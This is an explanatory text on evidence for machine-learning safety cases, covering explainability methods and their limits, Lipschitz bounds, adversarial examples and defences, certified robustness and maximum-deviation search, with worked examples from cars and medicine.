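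The researchers themselves did benefit from transparency, because they saw the large coefficient for bathrooms and knew at once which apartment the model would misprice. A safety reviewer does the same job as the researchers, with plenty of time and the aim of finding faults, which is rather different from using a model to price one apartment after another.

### Explaining a deep network from outside

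A reviewer can't understand what a deep network has learned by reading its weights. In *Explainability First!*, Borg (2019) describes how assessors of cars who trace a safety requirement to the part that fulfils it can arrive at a network with hundreds of millions of weights and no code to review. Borg asks whether the trace should lead to the network's architecture, its weights or even particular training examples. Post-hoc methods try to identify which parts of the input were responsible for an output, without interpreting the weights.

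A basic saliency map shows the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to each pixel. A pixel is bright if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights.

The gradient covers only tiny changes. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the map leaves this input dark, even though the output would be 0 without it. A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the slope on the way from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input:

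attribution = (input − baseline) × average slope along the way

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

**LIME.** This method builds a simple model that imitates the network around one input. It creates many variations of the input, for example by hiding parts of an image, and runs the network on each. It then fits a small linear model g to the network's outputs f by minimising

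Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the variations and those closest to the original count most. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They depend on what counts as close. If the network computes x³ and the input is 0, variations of ±0.1 give a slope of 0.01, while variations of ±2 give a slope of 4.

**SHAP** divides a model's output among its inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 0 normally, 2 in fog, 4 with worn tyres and 10 with both. Fog adds 2 if it is added first and 6 if it is added after worn tyres, so its share is the average, 4. Worn tyres add 4 or 8, so their share is 6. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. It replaces "absent" inputs with values from other examples, usually the training data. A model with 25 inputs has more than 33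 million combinations of present and absent inputs, so most programs estimate the result.

### Do the explanations match the model?

A saliency map that highlights the outline of a dog can look convincing without showing what the network has learned, because a program that only finds edges would produce much the same picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a test that replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, either layer by layer or all at once, and computes the map again. The random network has learned nothing, so if the map hardly changes, it can't have shown what the trained network learned. A second test compares the maps of a properly trained network with those of one trained on shuffled labels.

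*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that do not depend on the network's weights or its training data. Jia and colleagues note that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests for this dependence. They add that another evaluation also rated Grad-CAM highly but found gradients unremarkable. They also note that the field has no agreed way to compare methods.

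SHAP and Integrated Gradients have a different problem, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Both methods are "complete", which means that the attributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline:

sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

Both are also "linear". If a model is a sum of separate curves, each input gets the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model.

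An attribution method with these properties may still not show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model's only input is speed, and its output is 5 at the baseline speed of 30 km/h and 8 at the actual speed of 60 km/h. Any complete method must give speed an attribution of 3, whether the output is still rising at 60 km/h or peaked at 50 km/h and is now falling. An engineer could distinguish these cases by looking at a plot of output against speed, but not from the attribution.

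Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. They prove that if the models can be flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, no rule based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee better results than guessing when deciding whether the output rises or falls with a certain input. Always answering "rises" would be right for 100% of the rising models and 0% of the falling ones, and tossing a coin would be right for 50% of each. The two rates add up to 100% in both cases, and no such rule can guarantee a higher total. Similarly, an attribution of zero does not show that the output is insensitive to the input. One medical team had drawn that kind of conclusion when it took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria for a clinical trial made no difference to survival.

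The theorem covers the worst case, so SHAP may still often be right for the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and similar methods can also fail on average. The result doesn't apply to linear models, or to gradients when the question is about a tiny change. For larger changes, they recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times with different values of the input, as in the asthma check.

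Researchers have kept using the randomisation tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects in images, which is closer to what a car needs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. When the researchers randomised its weights, the maps changed a lot, which they take as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the test can only show whether a map depends on the weights, and a map that does can still mislead, as the attribution of 3 for speed does.

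There is also little sign of agreement on how much understanding would be enough. Interpretability is still ill-defined, so an assessor who receives a saliency map in 2026 has no accepted standard for judging whether it is adequate. Some researchers instead study the internal mechanisms of networks, mostly in language models.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She believes interpretable models need not be less accurate. Her central point, as Jia and colleagues summarise it, is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model on every input, people could use it in place of the model. So the explanation must differ from the model on some inputs, and the user generally doesn't know which.

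This is a strong argument against methods that imitate the network, such as LIME, but it is less convincing against gradients. A gradient correctly describes the slope of the network itself at one input, rather than the slope of a simplified copy. People go wrong when they interpret it as describing something else.

Some safety researchers use post-hoc explanations while accepting that they are imperfect. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, warn that even an explanation that imitates the model closely can mislead. It doesn't capture causes, a quite different explanation may fit equally well, and a small change in the input can produce a different explanation. They still consider such explanations useful for finding a model's weaknesses and working out why an accident happened. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial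 intelligence explainability*, also list accident investigators among the people who need explanations. They add that these methods describe what a model did without justifying it. An investigator who needs a justification has to go back to the people who chose the data and approved the model.

Jia and colleagues debugged a deep network that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They weren't sure whether to train it on patients who had come off the ventilator but needed a breathing tube again within 48 hours. So they trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with them wrongly predicted that this patient was ready. The team then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example pushed a prediction towards or away from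 the right answer. Three of the fifteen most harmful examples were patients who had needed the tube again, and the team left all such patients out of the training data.

This evidence is weak, because it concerns one test patient, and three out of fifteen may be due to chance if failures are common in the data. But the team already had a medical reason to suspect these patients, and it could compare the two networks directly.

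Most of the disagreement is about how an explanation is used. If it points to a fault, engineers can run the model to check for that fault, so a wrong explanation wastes some of their time. Rudin's objection is strongest when an explanation points to no fault and the safety case treats it as proof that there is none, because a wrong explanation can then hide a danger.

### What explanations can support in a safety case

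Jia and colleagues drew part of a safety case for their ventilator network, whose AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression. The top claim is that the network meets its safety requirement, which is to predict in time when a patient is ready. Explanations support three of the claims below it:

- **The training took safety into account.** The evidence is the work with influence functions.
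- **The network relies on medically sensible factors.** The evidence is a ranking of the inputs by a method called DeepLIFT, which compares the network's response to a patient with its response to a reference input. Sedation, oxygen supply and the ventilator's mode came out on top, as clinicians would expect. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero.
- **The network is robust.** The evidence is a set of counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's data that reverse the prediction. For one patient, the smallest alteration that the team found changed five of the 25 inputs.

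The ranking is useful because a doctor can object to it. If ethnicity had come first, the team would have had to find out why. The low scores are weaker evidence because they are averages over all patients and could hide a strong effect on a few. DeepLIFT scores also depend on the reference input, much as Integrated Gradients scores do. A more direct test would be to change the recorded gender of every test patient and count how many predictions change.

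The counterfactuals are even weaker evidence, because the search found a way to reverse the prediction with five changes but didn't rule out a way with two. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough, and they mark the claim as unfinished. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves, and that a network like theirs will often need clinical trials too.

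Ward and Habli provide a reusable argument for the claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in its intended context. Its author has to show three things:

- **Right method:** it explains the thing that people need to understand, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- **Right context:** the explanation reaches the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format:** that audience can understand it.

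Different readers need different explanations, as both Ward and Habli and McDermid and colleagues stress:

| Audience | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | During training and testing | Find weaknesses in the data and the model |
| Regulators | Before approval | Judge whether the model is fit for its purpose |
| Doctors and other expert users | With each prediction | Decide whether to act on it |
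| Accident investigators | After an accident | Find out why the model gave that output |

Ward and Habli apply the argument to a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second network turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Neither network is interpretable, but clinicians also go from scan to tissues to diagnosis, so they can follow the steps and look at the map alongside each result. The map is also faithful in a way that a post-hoc explanation isn't, because the second network uses the map as its input.

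A clinician who sees a wrong map therefore has a good reason to distrust the diagnosis. A correct map is less informative, since the second network can still produce a wrong diagnosis from it. Ward and Habli also assume that the map helps clinicians understand and verify the system's predictions. Given the results of the apartment experiments, a safety case should include a test of whether clinicians who see the map catch more wrong diagnoses than clinicians who don't.

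For a self-driving car, Ward and Habli suggest that an explanation may be necessary only after an incident. An investigator can then rerun the network on the same input, changing one thing at a time to see what would have altered the output. This works only if the car has stored the input and the manufacturer has kept the exact version of the network, so the safety case needs evidence of both.

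## How much can a small change in the input alter the output?

Counterfactuals like those for the ventilator network can't rule out a smaller change that would also reverse the prediction. To rule that out, engineers need a bound, a proven limit on how much the output can change when the input changes by a given amount. They can work out the exact limit for a linear model by hand from its weights, and a prototype classifier has an equally simple limit. A deep network also has a bound that is easy to compute, but it is usually too large to rule anything out.

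The Lipschitz constant is the usual way to express a limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes. It is the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input. If the constant is 3, the output never changes by more than three times as much as the input.

### Weighted sums

In a linear score s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, changing each input xᵢ by dᵢ changes the score by b₁d₁ + … + bₙdₙ. If no input moves by more than e, no term in this sum can be larger than e × |bᵢ|, so

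|change in s| ≤ e × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ|)

The score really can move this far. It does so when every input with a positive weight rises by e and every input with a negative weight falls by e. Here are the results for weights of size 0.1 and e = 0.01:

| Number of inputs | Largest change in score | Logistic probability, starting from 0.50 | Typical change if each input moves up or down at random |
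|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 100 | almost 1 | 0.3 |

The effects of random input changes on the output mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, while the worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A model with many inputs can therefore seem very stable in tests with random noise and still fail under a small, deliberately chosen change.

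A safety case can use the bound to extend a test result to nearby readings. Suppose a model has a thousand inputs, and the sensor's data sheet limits the error in each to 0.01. If a test case's score is more than 1.0 from the decision threshold, the model makes the same decision for every reading within that error. If the inputs have different error limits, the bound becomes e₁|b₁| + … + eₙ|bₙ|.

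### Distances to a prototype

A prototype classifier measures the distance d from the input x to a prototype w. By the triangle inequality, the direct route from a changed input x′ to w can't be longer than the detour through x:

d(x′, w) ≤ d(x′, x) + d(x, w)

The same holds with x and x′ swapped, so the distance to the prototype can't change by more than the distance the input moves. The Lipschitz constant is 1, whatever the training data.

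If a classifier gives an input the class of the nearest prototype, the margin is half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest prototype of another class and its distance to the nearest prototype of its own class. Suppose these distances are 7 and 4. A move of length r can reduce the 7 by r and increase the 4 by r, so the class is guaranteed to stay the same only while r is below 1.5.

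The number of features still matters if the error limit applies to each feature separately. An error of 0.5 in each of 64 features moves the input a straight-line distance of 0.5 × √64 = 4.

For the tyre-noise classifier, the bound needs another term because the position of the "dry" prototype depends on the car's speed. In the invented example, the polynomial added 0.08 and 0.04 to the two features for each km/h, so a 10 km/h error in the speed sensor misplaces the prototype by about 0.9. That error alone would use up nearly half of the wet road's margin of 2.

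The step from sound to features also needs a limit on how much it can enlarge a change. If it can enlarge a change by a factor of 10, the constant from microphone to distance is 10 instead of 1. A plain logarithm has no finite constant, but engineers can add a small positive number c to the sound energy before taking the logarithm, which keeps the slope at or below 1/c.

### Products of layers

In a typical layer of a deep network, only the multiplication by the table of weights W can enlarge a change. The added constants cancel when one compares two inputs, and replacing negative numbers with zero never pushes two numbers further apart. The multiplication enlarges a change by at most the norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen any list of numbers. Each layer passes its change on to the next, so the factors multiply:

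|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × |x′ − x|

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, derived this bound and computed the factors for AlexNet, an image classifier. Its eight layers of weights have factors of at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Although each factor is modest, their product is about 793,000.

*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) shows that an input change of length ε cannot alter a network's classification if ε × (Lipschitz constant) < δ/√2, where δ is the gap between the network's highest and second-highest outputs. With a gap of 10 and a Lipschitz constant of 793,000, this guarantees that the class stays the same only for changes shorter than about 0.000009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, changing one pixel by one step is more than 400 times that length.

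The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the product of the layers' norms. Suppose one layer doubles its first number and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave positive numbers unchanged. A stack of ten such pairs has a bound of about a million and a true constant of 1. The product equals the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely so. The bound also has to hold for every possible input, including meaningless ones.

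Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (*LiST*, 2026), so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) suggests bounding the slope only near a given input, where the bound may be much smaller than the global one.

Measuring the slope on examples is not enough, because it can miss the steep directions. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the largest local Lipschitz constant was about a thousand times the constant computed empirically. The slope also decreased quickly with distance from each sample, so the steep regions are easy to overlook.

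### Steep is not the same as discontinuous

A derivation by Szegedy and colleagues shows that the output of a deep network is continuous, meaning that it can't jump. Yet people often explain the difference between simple models and deep networks by calling the networks discontinuous. Burton and colleagues credit their tyre-noise classifier with an "absence of discontinuities", and even Szegedy and colleagues describe what deep networks learn as "fairly discontinuous" in their abstract.

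Most deep networks are continuous because they consist of weighted sums and other continuous steps. The final label jumps at a threshold, but so does the tyre-noise classifier's. A small decision tree is discontinuous, even though it is one of the most readable models. If it splits patients at age 65, a one-day difference in age can move a patient to a branch with a very different predicted risk.

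For a safety case, it matters how sharply a model's output can change with its input and whether anyone can prove a useful limit on that change. A linear model's output can change sharply, but the exact limit can be calculated from its weights. Even when a deep neural network's output is constant around an input, proving this may take a lot of computation.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers call the altered input in an adversarial attack an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network choose a particular wrong class. They succeeded with every image and network they tried. For AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

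The experiments on handwritten digits included linear models. The last column of the table gives the average distortion per pixel needed to make a model misclassify every training image.

| Model | Test error without attack | Distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, strong penalty on large weights | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 |
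| Network on top of an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The ordinary linear model was about as fragile as the network and made almost five times as many errors. Penalising large weights made it less fragile, as the formula for weighted sums predicts, but raised its test error to 20%. Random noise did much less harm than deliberately chosen changes. In the networks with two hidden layers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and a standard deviation of 0.3 led to an error rate of about 5%.

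The attacks also carried over between models. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial examples for one and enlarged the distortion to 0.1. The enlarged examples fooled the other network 43% of the time, compared with about 3% for random noise of the same size. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore a weak defence, since an attacker can train a similar model and use it to develop adversarial examples.

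Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the model's error changes with each pixel, and then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

For a logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method produces exactly the worst case from the formula for weighted sums. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test on a model of this kind that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. That is a large change for a photograph, but these digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

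On all ten digits, the same attack gave an error rate of 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a deep network. However, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was higher, at 97.6% compared with 79.3% for the linear classifier.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks are fragile because they behave too much like linear models. If that explanation were right, a network should behave as a single linear function all the way from an image to its adversarial version. The paper found that the two usually lie in different linear regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic is still correct for linear models, but it is at best part of the explanation for deep networks.

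Another of their arguments has held up better. Unlike a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere, a deep network can, at least in principle, be flat around each training example and still give different answers to different examples, if training finds the right weights.

They also tested a model that, like a prototype classifier, responds only near stored points. The attack raised its error rate to 55.4%, but the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Given pure random noise, it never identified a digit, while the linear classifier did so for 59.8% of the noise images and a deep network for 98.35%. This is an advantage where a system has a safe fallback for low confidence, as the tyre-noise classifier does. But such models generalise poorly, and testing with a one-step attack aimed at causing errors doesn't show how they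 would respond to an attack aimed at producing high confidence.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. For each example, the computer first looks for the change of at most ε that increases the error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that altered example:

minimise, over the weights: average of ( largest error for any change up to ε )

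If each input can change by at most e, the worst change for logistic regression can be calculated without a search, because it shifts the score by e times the sum of the absolute weights. For a deep network, the usual method takes several small gradient steps to approximate the worst change, but may miss it.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits altered by their one-step attack, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions. The adversarially trained network's average confidence was still 81.4% on the attacked digits it misclassified, so an alarm triggered by low confidence would have missed many of the errors.

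Testing such defences is difficult, because an attack that fails may just be a weak attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts how a standard set of four attacks, AutoAttack, showed that earlier papers had often overestimated their defences by more than ten percentage points. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected all 186 defended models from RobustBench, a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, and compared them with ordinary models. The most robust ones are:

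| Image set | Largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The robust models are less accurate partly because they often use older designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Many of these matches are approximate.

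The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible now. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims 76.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. But its network makes random choices as it runs, and the researchers tested it with a different version of AutoAttack that averages over those choices. The result therefore doesn't show that the network beats the 75.3% in the table.

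Even if it did, an attacker could still fool the network on nearly one image in four. A safety case that allows one failure in a thousand can't rely on this defence unless there are also good reasons to expect very few attacks. The defence may not work against other kinds of change. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark of 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

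### Networks with a bound built in

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a model's true robustness, since a better attack might find more errors. A proof gives a lower limit, because it covers only the images shown to withstand every change of the stated size.

One way to prove a limit on how much the output can change is to design the network so that the product of its layer norms is small and close to the network's true maximum sensitivity. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use weight matrices that only rotate or reflect their input, so every norm is exactly 1. The other steps don't enlarge changes either, so the bound for the whole network is 1, however many layers it has. Checking an image takes one run of the network and a comparison of its outputs.

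The best of these networks classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly, and for 41.2% of images there is also a proof that no change with a straight-line length of up to 36/255 would alter the correct answer. A version trained for changes of length up to 1 classifies 41.0% correctly, with a proof for 22.4%. Hu and colleagues report that accuracy keeps improving as the networks grow, up to two billion parameters, but it is still far below 91%.

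These percentages aren't comparable with those for adversarial training, because the size of a change is measured differently for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If each value changes by 4/255, the straight-line length of the change is about 6, more than 40 times the 36/255 for which the 41.2% holds.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for almost any classifier, without requiring knowledge of its internals. The system adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and outputs the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact guarantee for normally distributed noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

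Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ, and the classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "pedestrian". If someone changes the input by a length r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r, but it still overlaps with the old cloud. The share can therefore drop only so far:

new share ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse lookup. "Pedestrian" certainly keeps the majority as long as the right-hand side is above one half, which means

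r < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, no change of length up to 0.64 can alter the answer. With p = 99%, the limit is 1.16. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasises that the bound doesn't depend on the classifier's architecture or the input, so it applies to a decision tree as well as a deep network.

The true p is unknown, so the system estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability, not certainty. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, which amounts to more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image. Engineers can do this in advance for test images, but the guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the car also has to run the classifier many times on each camera image while driving. Engineers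 can use fewer copies there, but this weakens the guarantee.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. A larger σ extends the guarantee but hides more of the image. An ordinary classifier performs poorly on noisy images, and training it on them lowers its accuracy on clean ones (*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, 2026). Some researchers instead remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, before they run the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the cleaned images still differ from real ones, and that the difference grows as more noise is added. They retrained the classifier on the most harmful of these differences and report the best certified accuracy so far for this approach on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

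A guarantee that covers larger changes isn't always safer. Suppose a distant pedestrian takes up 5 by 10 pixels, and each of the 150 colour values differs from the road behind by 0.2. Adding the pedestrian to the empty scene is a change of length 0.2 × √150, or about 2.4. If a network is guaranteed to answer "road clear" after any change to the empty scene of length up to 3, it must also answer "road clear" when the pedestrian is there. Engineers have to choose a guaranteed length below the length of the smallest change that ought to alter the answer.

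### Attacks, sensor noise and weather

Attacks, noise and weather change the input in different ways and need different evidence, though safety engineers often use "robustness" to cover all three. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) covers changes in the environment and malicious inputs in separate sections.

**Deliberate attack.** The safety case has to identify who could alter the input and what they would gain. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, so a car that reads signs with a camera needs evidence that it can withstand deliberately chosen changes. To attack the tyre-noise classifier, someone would have to produce a suitable sound at the wheels of a moving car, and anyone able to do that probably has easier ways to cause a crash. The classifier's safety case could reasonably treat attacks as a minor risk, as long as it states the assumption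 that nobody can tamper with the signal between the microphone and the classifier.

**Sensor noise** affects every system. If the noise is random, worst-case bounds are stricter than necessary, and engineers can instead add noise at the level measured in the real sensor and count the resulting errors. Burton and colleagues did this in a simulation with recorded and synthetic sounds. Some sensor errors are not random. If a fault raises all thousand inputs of a linear model by 0.01 and all the weights are positive, nothing cancels and the score moves by the full 1.0. Safety cases should cover such shared errors separately, and a worst-case bound is a good way to do it.

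**Weather, lighting and dirt** are natural corruptions, and they are usually much too large for any of the guarantees above. A crude model of fog mixes every pixel with white:

x′ = (1 − t) × x + t

A light haze (t = 0.2) raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.2, or 51 brightness steps. The attacks on the leaderboard are allowed to change a pixel by at most eight steps, so accuracy under those attacks is poor evidence of accuracy in fog. Bunzel warns that results may differ for corrupted inputs.

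On the other hand, fog isn't chosen to exploit the model's weakest point, and this crude simulation of it has only one setting, t. Engineers can run every test image at t = 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and record where the errors begin. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones and blurs the light of headlamps, so they also need recordings from foggy roads. Every safety case for a system that works outdoors needs this kind of evidence, whether the model is a linear regression or a deep network.

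## Can the worst output be found before the model is used?

The sensitivity bounds cover small changes around a chosen input. A safety case would be stronger if it also covered inputs that nobody has thought to try. For some simple models, a computer can search every possible input and find the worst output almost instantly. The same search is sometimes possible for a deep network, but it can take too long to be practical.

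### Comparing a model with one that people trust

Engineers first have to decide what "worst" means. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a paper from IBM Research, measure how far a model departs from a reference model, which is a second model that people already consider safe. They call the largest gap the maximum deviation:

maximum deviation = largest value of D( f(x), f₀(x) ) over all inputs x in C

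Here f is the new model, f₀ is the reference model, and D measures the difference between their outputs, for example between two predicted probabilities. C is the certification set, which should contain every input the model could conceivably receive.

The reference model can be a formula that experts have used for decades, such as the CHADS₂ score for stroke risk, a decision tree that engineers have checked, or the previous version of a product. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts some updates to medical devices if the maker shows that the new version is substantially equivalent to the approved one. Wei and colleagues suggest using a small maximum deviation as evidence of this equivalence. The simplest reference model always gives the same output, such as the average prediction, and the search is then for the output furthest from that constant value.

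An input's likelihood doesn't affect whether it belongs in the certification set. The set includes a body temperature of 27°C, although hardly any patient is that cold. A terrible output for one patient in a billion would barely affect the failure rate in Burton's acceptance criterion, but it can determine the maximum deviation by itself. The set can also extend beyond the training data, so engineers can search a model trained on men for its worst output on women.

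### Trees and additive models

A decision tree gives the same output for every input that reaches the same leaf. To compare two trees, a computer only has to check the pairs of leaves, one from each tree, that some input can reach.

Suppose two trees predict the probability of ice on a road. The reference tree looks only at the air temperature, while the new tree also considers whether the road is wet. In this invented example, the numbers in brackets are the predictions and the cells show the difference between them:

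| | New tree: below 3°C and wet (0.7) | New tree: below 3°C and dry (0.2) | New tree: 3°C or above (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference tree: below 0°C (0.6)** | 0.1 | 0.4 | no overlap |
| **Reference tree: 0°C or above (0.1)** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The maximum deviation is 0.6, which occurs on wet roads between 0°C and 3°C. Two trees with 32 leaves each have at most 1,024 pairs of leaves to check, however many inputs there are.

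In an additive model, a computer can find the highest output by finding the highest point of each input's curve separately and adding them up. With 20 inputs of 50 values each, this takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 evaluations. Checking every combination would take 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴, evaluations, which at a billion per second would last roughly 20 million times the age of the universe.

The same 1,000 evaluations also give the lowest possible score. Converting scores into probabilities keeps them in the same order, so the highest and lowest scores give the highest and lowest probabilities. If the reference model is constant, the maximum deviation is at one of these two extremes. If it is a tree, the computer repeats the search within each of the tree's leaves. A linear model is even easier to search, because each input's contribution is largest at one end of its range.

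The shortcut works only if the inputs can vary independently. If a model has terms for pairs of inputs, as the pneumonia model does, the computer has to search the inputs in each pair together. Real inputs also depend on each other. If a hospital's certification set allows every age and every weight, it includes newborns who weigh 90 kg, and the search may report one of them as the worst case. Wei and colleagues suggest instead drawing a small box around each recorded example and searching only inside the boxes. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it can miss a patient who is unlike anyone in the records.

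### Tree ensembles and black boxes

An ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many trees, so the computer has to pick one leaf from each tree, and all the chosen leaves must overlap. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of trees, but Wei and colleagues avoid checking most of them. After choosing leaves from the first few trees, their method takes the most extreme leaf from each remaining tree that overlaps with those already chosen. These extra leaves may not overlap with each other, so combining their outputs with the others gives an upper limit on the deviation in this branch of the search. If the limit is below the largest deviation already found, the computer skips the branch. If time runs out, the search still gives lower and upper limits on the maximum deviation.

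In a test on income data, the upper limit fell as the researchers added trees to a random forest, a common type of ensemble. They think averaging over more trees may make the model smoother. Although nobody can read a large forest, adding trees made this one easier to vouch for.

For a black box, the computer can only try inputs and see what comes out. The worst output it finds may not be the worst there is. Wei and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks faster if both models are interpretable, in the sense that each consists of a few pieces with a limited slope. For pieces with a finite Lipschitz constant, after q tries the error is at most proportional to

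(π/q)^(1/(d + 2))

where d is the number of inputs and π is the number of pieces where the two models overlap. This is a real advantage in theory, but with 20 inputs, halving the limit on the error takes 2²², or about four million, times as many tries. Simple models are much easier to search mainly because of the shortcuts for trees and additive models. The proof also gives no advantage when only the reference model is interpretable.

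### What the search found

The main case studies by Wei and colleagues use public data on incomes and on mortgage applications. On the income data, they compared an additive model with a decision tree. As they enlarged the boxes around the recorded examples, the worst cases converged on people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The additive model's curve for capital losses dips in that range, which lowers the predicted chance of a high income. This makes little sense, because people who report capital losses on their tax returns usually have high incomes. The dip may be an artefact of training. The search located it directly, though a careful reader of the curves could also have seen it.

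The other case is a simplified mortgage decision, in which a bank trusts a decision tree and wants to replace it with an additive model. The search found two kinds of disagreement:

| | Applicant | Decision tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model much more favourable | Debts above 52% of income, but asked for preapproval | Low chance of approval | Much higher, because it gives preapproval requests a large weight |
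| New model much less favourable | Debts at 52% of income, loan slightly larger than the value of the home, income of at most $28,500 | 65% chance of approval | Much lower |

In the first case, an expert might prefer the tree's prediction, because a request for preapproval doesn't make a heavily indebted applicant safer. In the second, the additive model's prediction seems more sensible, since the tree gives this applicant the same 65% as everyone else in the leaf. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that a large deviation isn't always a fault, and that developers shouldn't choose a model just because it has the smallest deviation. The same applies to the wet road just above freezing, because a road surface can be colder than the air.

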